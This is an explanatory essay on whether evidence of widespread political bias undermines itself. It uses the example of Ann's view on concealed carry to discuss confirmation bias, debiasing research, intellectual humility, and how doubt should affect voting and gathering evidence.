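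In a 1998 review, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is strong and pervasive. He conceded that his review might itself be an example, since he could not easily rule that out while maintaining that the bias is so widespread.

Mugg and Khalidi think the paradox arises only for a bias that affects scientific reasoning, is hard to avoid, and occurs in situations much like the research itself. Neglecting how common a disease is when interpreting a test result doesn't qualify, because researchers can easily correct for it once they think of it. Confirmation bias may well qualify, and partisan bias could too when psychologists study politics.

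Critics can often avoid the paradox by pointing to an ordinary mistake. David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported that people who lack a skill tend to overestimate their ability. When critics attributed the result to a statistical error, Dunning replied that they were accusing him of being incompetent without noticing it, as his theory predicted. Mugg and Khalidi answer that he could simply have been wrong about the statistics and too confident about them. Likewise, Tappin and colleagues criticised the design of experiments on partisan bias without accusing anyone of partisanship.

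Self-undermining is harder to avoid when the critic's explanation is another bias. Gerd Gigerenzer accuses many psychologists of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no error at all. But he is attributing a systematic bias to his colleagues, so he may have the tendency himself. Mugg and Khalidi see no way for him to avoid this problem.

If Ann dismisses the research on partisan bias because biased psychologists produced it, she has to accept that bias can mislead trained people who know about it and take precautions. That is awkward if she thinks her own view of guns is unaffected. But a few biased psychologists wouldn't establish premise 2 of the symmetry argument, which says that the bias is *common*. Mugg and Khalidi think it would be odd if only psychologists reasoned this way. Their point gives the premise some support, but much less than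 sound experiments would.

### The politics of psychologists

Most American social psychologists are liberal, so Ann can reasonably ask whether their politics affected their results. If so, we would expect them to exaggerate conservatives' bias and overlook liberals'. Yet the meta-analysis of partisan bias found about as much in liberals as in conservatives. Mostly liberal researchers are worth listening to when they report that liberals are biased too, just as Aksel's father is when he admits that Kirsten played better. Their politics could still affect which questions they ask and which answers they count as mistakes.

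A more serious problem is that psychologists of any politics may benefit from finding bias, so hiring more conservative psychologists wouldn't solve it. Mugg and Khalidi mention a 1984 analysis in which papers reporting biases were cited significantly more often than papers that reported none. The difference between published and unpublished experiments on partisan bias also suggests that psychologists benefit from finding it.

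Experimental findings nevertheless have support that political opinions usually lack. In the studies with tables of crime figures, researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions and used arithmetic to check who had read the table correctly, so a researcher's opinion of guns could have little effect on either step. Other teams could also repeat the work, and those that did mostly failed to find that numerical skill makes partisan bias worse. Ann's opinion about concealed carry has probably never been tested in a way that could so clearly show it to be wrong.

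Mugg and Khalidi point out that a second team can reproduce a result and still misinterpret it in the same way, and that peer reviewers may share the researchers' blind spots. One remedy is *adversarial collaboration*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. This protects against biases that the two sides don't share. A liberal and a conservative who both hope to find partisan bias would therefore be a poor pair to test whether psychologists exaggerate it. One of them should expect people to be fairly reasonable.

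Even without formal collaboration, critics can examine a study's methods instead of its authors' motives. Hedden has argued that much of the evidence for hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, is misguided. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* replies that psychologists often recognise the points he relies on and design their studies accordingly. Readers can check who is right without knowing anyone's politics.

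### Why the doubt doesn't cancel out

It might seem that Ann will keep switching between distrusting her reasoning and trusting it. If she believes that she is biased, she should distrust the reasoning that led her to that belief. Once she distrusts that reasoning, she has no reason to think she is biased, so she can trust it again.

She goes round only if she has to accept or reject the evidence completely. A toy calculation shows what can happen when doubt comes in degrees. Let b be Ann's confidence that she is biased about guns. The research alone would put b at 0.8, but the more biased she thinks she is, the less she trusts her reading of the research. Suppose she discounts the 0.8 by half of b. Then b has to satisfy:

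b = 0.8(1 − 0.5b)

This gives b = 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. If she works it out in stages, she goes from 0.80 to 0.48, then 0.61, then 0.56, and each change is smaller than the last. Weiner's equation has the same form, with 1 in place of 0.8.

The figures are invented, but the doubt remains even with much harsher ones. If Ann discounts by the whole of b instead of half, she still ends with a b of 0.44. With the same reliabilities as before (0.9 when she reasons well and 0.6 when she is biased), her expected reliability is 0.66 without any discount. It rises to 0.73 when b is 0.57, still well below 0.9.

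The calculation also assumes that bias would make Ann *overestimate* how biased she is, but the blind spot experiments suggest the reverse. If the blind spot has affected her reading of the research, she should correct for it by raising b.

### When a self-undermining argument can succeed

An argument that casts some doubt on its own premises can survive if it still leaves some reason to accept them. The symmetry argument can meet this condition because it concludes that Ann should lower her confidence, not that she should give up her view. A stronger version that required her to suspend judgment on everything able people dispute would fail. She would have to suspend judgment on that requirement, since able people dispute it too, and would lose her reason for applying it to politics.

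An argument is also less likely to undermine itself if its support comes from outside the subject it casts doubt on. Ann can learn about the blind spot from studies unrelated to politics, such as the airport survey. Philosophers' disputes about higher-order evidence don't divide along party lines either, so political bias gives little reason to distrust their arguments. The research comparing liberals with conservatives is less independent, because political bias could affect the researchers directly. And if someone extends the symmetry argument from politics to every controversial belief, its support is no longer independent, because step 5 is itself controversial.

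Finally, an argument can start from premises that the person it addresses already accepts. If someone's beliefs lead to a conclusion she rejects, she has a problem whether or not anyone else shares those beliefs. Ann already thinks that bias explains Ben's opinion of concealed carry, and she probably learned to recognise bias by watching people like him. If she decides that nobody can reliably detect bias, she has to withdraw her charge against Ben.

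That would free her from the borrowed premise, but if she can't call Ben biased and has no other reason to think him less reliable, his disagreement should worry her more than it did before. The argument also can't use the borrowed premise against someone who has never explained an opponent's view by bias, so for that person it has to rely on the experiments.

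## What should a person who accepts the argument do?

Suppose Ann decides that bias has probably affected her view that concealed carry reduces crime, and she lowers her credence in that claim to 0.6. She still thinks the claim is more likely true than false, so she hasn't suspended judgment. She also hasn't decided whether to look for better evidence or whether to act differently. How she should act depends on both how confident she is and what happens if she is wrong.

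### Voting at 60 percent

Suppose Ann's state holds a referendum on a concealed carry law, and she cares only about violent crime. The law will prevent 100 violent crimes a year if she is right that it reduces crime, and cause 100 extra if she is wrong. At 60 percent confidence, she should expect it to prevent 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 crimes a year, so she has a reason to vote for it. She would have voted the same way at 90 percent confidence. If she abstains, she leaves the decision to people who may know no more than she does.

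Now suppose the law would cause 200 extra crimes a year if she is wrong. At 60 percent confidence, she should expect it to cause 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 extra crimes a year, so she should vote against it, even though she still thinks it would probably reduce crime. At 75 percent, she should have voted for it. The two options are equally good at two-thirds confidence, so losing confidence changes her vote only if she falls from above that level to below it.

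Lower confidence also gives Ann more reason to look for evidence. In the first version, suppose that her vote decides the result and that she could find out for certain whether the law works. Finding out would raise the number of crimes she expects to prevent from 80 to 90 if she is 90 percent confident, and from 20 to 60 if she is 60 percent confident. No real study would make her certain, but a good one is worth more to her the less sure she is. She might also prefer a law that expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, since that would leave time to collect better figures.

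### What reduces bias?

Ann could also try to become less biased, but simply resolving to be fair may not do much. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested another method in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One was about how people assess new evidence on social issues, and the other was about how they check a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by instructing them to or by using materials that made opposite possibilities more noticeable. This corrected bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

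Ann could use this method on a study that favours concealed carry by asking whether she would rate its methods as highly if it had found that crime rose. That gives her something specific to do, whereas someone who already feels fair may not know how to follow an instruction to be fair.

A more recent experiment, with methods fixed in advance, was less encouraging. It tested asking people to consider the opposite, teaching them about bias, and appealing to social norms. None of the three significantly reduced people's tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supported their views. The appeal to social norms did make people less inclined to choose only information that supported their views, but there was little sign that the other two methods did.

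Even if considering the opposite works in a laboratory, people may find it hard to do alone. Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, consider it the most effective method available but note that someone usually guides participants in experiments. Ann would have to remember to use it at the right moment, and her bias might keep her from thinking of plausible alternatives. Kenyon and Beaulac also cite Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, who found in 2002 that people who had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently became more inclined to see the actual outcome as inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. Ann may do better to look for one or two strong objections than to attempt a long list.

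Kenyon and Beaulac also argue that teaching people about biases isn't enough. Because of the bias blind spot, students who have learned about a bias may still not see it in themselves, and asking themselves whether they are being fair can leave them more confident in a biased judgment.

Recent evidence on teaching is slightly more positive. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies in the main analysis, training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average trained student did better than roughly 60 percent of untrained ones. But every trial had either clear weaknesses or too little information to rule them out, and it is uncertain whether the benefits last outside the classroom.

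The average also hides the result for confirmation bias, which matters in politics. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the researchers report that this bias proved almost impossible to shift. Games worked better than lectures, and the best training let students make decisions and see at once where they had gone wrong. People rarely get such quick feedback on their political opinions. Ann may never find out whether a gun law reduced crime.

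A person who accepts the argument could practise on questions that have clear answers, but the skill might not carry over to politics. Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield note in *Giving Debiasing Away* that people who learn to think critically about one subject often fail to do so in another. They mention the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes but believed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, despite overwhelming evidence against it.

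For these reasons, Kenyon and Beaulac recommend changing the situations in which people make judgments. They compare this to teaching a gambling addict to stay away from the casino, rather than only to resist once he is inside. For example, an employer can hide applicants' names so that a biased member of the hiring committee can't act on them. In a 2005 study, evaluators tended to define merit in ways that favoured men for the job, but they did so less when they committed to criteria before learning about the candidates.

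Ann and Ben could do something similar. They could agree on what makes a crime study good, ask a friend to remove the results from several studies, and grade the methods before seeing the results. Kenyon and Beaulac admit there is little direct evidence that people can learn to set up such arrangements for themselves. But this arrangement doesn't require Ann to notice her own bias, which is hard to do by introspection.

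### Knowledge of bias as ammunition

Learning about bias could even make Ann worse at judging evidence, if she uses it only to dismiss her opponents' views. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts say they are 99 percent sure, they are right only about 70 percent of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. Her reply, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!", suggested that she planned to use it against other people.

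Yudkowsky (2007), in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, warns that knowing about biases gives people more ways to reject whatever they dislike. He had told one acquaintance that clever people can argue their way out of anything. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a clever arguer without pointing to any flaw in his claim. Yudkowsky calls such a reply a "Fully General Counterargument" because people can use it against any claim. He now tries not to mention overconfidence to an audience until he has explained how people use such ideas selectively.

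His evidence is mostly anecdotal. He also relies on Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable people were more biased, but they measured knowledge of politics rather than knowledge of biases. Still, the danger is plausible, and the symmetry argument could be misused in the same way. Ann could quote it to Ben as a reason for him to be less confident and never apply it to herself.

Scott Alexander recommends looking for one's own biases, though he thinks accusing other people of bias is useful only in special cases. In his Slate Star Codex essay, he argues that people know more about their own histories than strangers do, and are less likely to accuse themselves of invented biases. They can also investigate a possible bias out of curiosity, without having to defend themselves. He suspects he is biased against communism because many of the communists he has met were nasty and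 tried to hurt him, so he reads more communist books and looks for good communist arguments.

The blind spot experiments give some reason to doubt that people are so honest about themselves. But Alexander only had to remember some unpleasant people and realise they might have affected his opinion of communism, not catch himself reasoning badly about it. Ann can likewise notice that she belongs to a shooting club, even if she never feels that this affects how she reads crime studies.

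### Are humble people less biased?

Psychologists have also studied whether some people are less prone to political bias. They use the term *intellectual humility* to mean, roughly, a willingness to examine one's beliefs and change them when good evidence contradicts them. In *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, Bowes, Costello and colleagues (2022) measured intellectual humility in two samples from the general public (498 and 477 participants) and gave them several tests of political bias.

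Bowes describes three of these tests in an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, participants read about a Republican and a Democrat, each accused of changing positions to win votes. Humbler participants were less likely to condemn the other party's candidate. They were also better at recognising that arguments for and against their own views were equally strong, and they chose to read more political articles that contradicted their views. The link between humility and lower bias was about the same on the left and the right. It also held among people with strong political convictions, so a person doesn't have to be unsure of everything to be humble in this sense.

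Other researchers have had less success finding such a link. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* predicted that humbler people would be less biased toward their own side, but found no significant correlation. An unplanned analysis that took party affiliation into account did find a correlation of −0.17, which accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in bias. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews several studies of a related trait, open-minded thinking, which was linked to most other biases but generally not to favouring one's own side.

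Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that humility reduces bias. People who are less biased for some other reason might come to see themselves as humble, or a weak attachment to a party might make people both humbler and fairer. To find out, psychologists would have to increase humility in a randomly chosen group and check whether that group became less biased. Bowes treats the question as open. Someone who scores high on a humility questionnaire therefore shouldn't treat the score as proof that she judges politics fairly.

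### Reading the other side

Joshi argues in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* that disagreement can give people a reason to gather evidence as well as to lower their confidence. ("Zetetic" means relating to inquiry.) Political opponents usually follow different news, so Ben may have seen evidence that Ann hasn't. Joshi recommends reading cogent defences of the opposing position and listening to its well-informed supporters.

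Examining an opponent's evidence can be worthwhile even if the opponent is a poor judge. In Joshi's example, Smith has seen Jones put the murder weapon in his study. Smith is convinced that Jones is guilty and refuses to investigate further. A detective might give Smith's verdict no weight, but should still ask what Smith saw. So even if Ann thinks Ben is anti-reliable about guns, she may have a reason to read the studies he relies on.

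Ann wouldn't gain anything by adopting some of her opponents' views at random, because that wouldn't teach her anything about the issues. She agrees with her party on all nine of the issues in Joshi's argument about clustered opinions, and she could make this look less suspicious by switching sides on four of them. But if she has a 60 percent chance of being right about each issue, switching lowers the number she should expect to get right from 5.4 to 4.6. If her views are no better than guesses, switching doesn't change that number.

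Choosing opposing articles at random is a little better, but Ann may find a bad one, refute it easily and become surer of herself. Good sources carry some risk too. Taber and Lodge found that people could move further apart after reading a balanced set of arguments, because they attacked the ones they disliked. Ann should therefore agree with Ben on how to grade the studies before she reads them.

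### Do the stubborn gain influence?

A side that does all this alone may lose political influence. Joshi takes the problem from the philosopher Alex Worsnip, who imagines two groups that disagree. One moderates its views because of the disagreement, and the other refuses to. If everyone then votes on their current beliefs, policy shifts toward the stubborn group just because it was stubborn, which seems unfair.

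Worsnip suggests that people should vote on their *personal take*, their own judgment of the first-order evidence, while allowing for disagreement in what they believe. Ann might think the crime figures favour concealed carry, be only 60 percent confident in the policy because so many people disagree, and vote for it anyway. This isn't dishonest if a vote is supposed to report how the evidence looks to the voter. It may also make elections more accurate, because if voters all moved toward each other's views beforehand, their votes wouldn't show what each of them knew.

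This proposal works better for disagreement than for bias. If liking guns has distorted how Ann reads the crime figures, her personal take is distorted too, and voting on it passes the distortion on to the result. Opposite biases may partly cancel out across the electorate, but only if they are about equally strong and common.

Joshi accepts Worsnip's solution for the original problem but argues that it fails when humility leads people to gather evidence. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about how many hours of training a carry permit should require. One group wants none and the other wants 40, while the total evidence supports 20. The first group reads widely and moves to 20, and the second reads nothing new. The first group can't fall back on its personal take, because that is now 20 hours too. If legislators settle on the average, the requirement rises from 20 hours to 30, so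 the policy gets worse even though one group has found the right answer.

Joshi considers three ways the first group could avoid this, and he thinks all of them have serious costs:

- It could refuse to read the other side's evidence. But people can't tell whether their usual sources are good enough without looking beyond them.
- It could read the evidence and keep voting for no training. Its members would then be voting against their own judgment, perhaps on the basis of what they knew twenty years ago.
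- It could check how much the other group has read and vote strategically to make up for it. That would be insincere, and people often misjudge even what their opponents believe, let alone what evidence they have seen.

He concludes that no answer is fully satisfactory. Any of the three might be best in some circumstances, but people would have to give up some rationality, sincerity or fairness.

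How serious the problem is depends on how a society turns opinions into policy. The training example assumed that legislators take the average, but the results differ if voters decide by majority. If the group that wanted no training is slightly larger, its reading changes the result from 0 hours to 20, which is an improvement. If it is slightly smaller, the result is 40 hours whether or not it reads anything. Its reading does not make the policy worse in either case.

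A side doesn't always lose votes when its supporters become less confident, either. In the first version of the referendum, Ann votes the same way at 60 percent confidence as at 90. The stubborn are more likely to gain between elections, since someone who is 60 percent sure may donate and campaign less than someone who has no doubts.

Bargaining is the hardest case for humble people, but they needn't concede whatever a stubborn opponent demands. The first group can say openly that it thinks 20 hours is right and refuse to accept 30 unless the other side produces new evidence. This is sincere, though the two sides may not reach an agreement.

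### Humility as an excuse

Some people might respond to the argument by withdrawing from politics. Dan Williams warns against this in his Persuasion essay and calls it intellectual defeatism. Pointing out everyone else's biases lets a person feel superior to both sides without risking being wrong. Williams worries that a focus on universal bias has affected his writing, though he thinks arrogance is a much more common fault in politics than excessive humility.

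The symmetry argument doesn't justify withdrawing, because at 60 percent Ann still has a view. It also doesn't require her to treat every opinion as equally good. Lilienfeld and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to reduce bias could encourage such relativism, especially where one side has hardly any case, as with terrorism against civilians. They reply that people should learn to understand opposing views but need not accept them as equally valid, and that understanding a view can make its mistakes easier to find.

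Ann can tell Ben that she is only about 60 percent sure that concealed carry reduces crime, and she can say which figures would change her mind.
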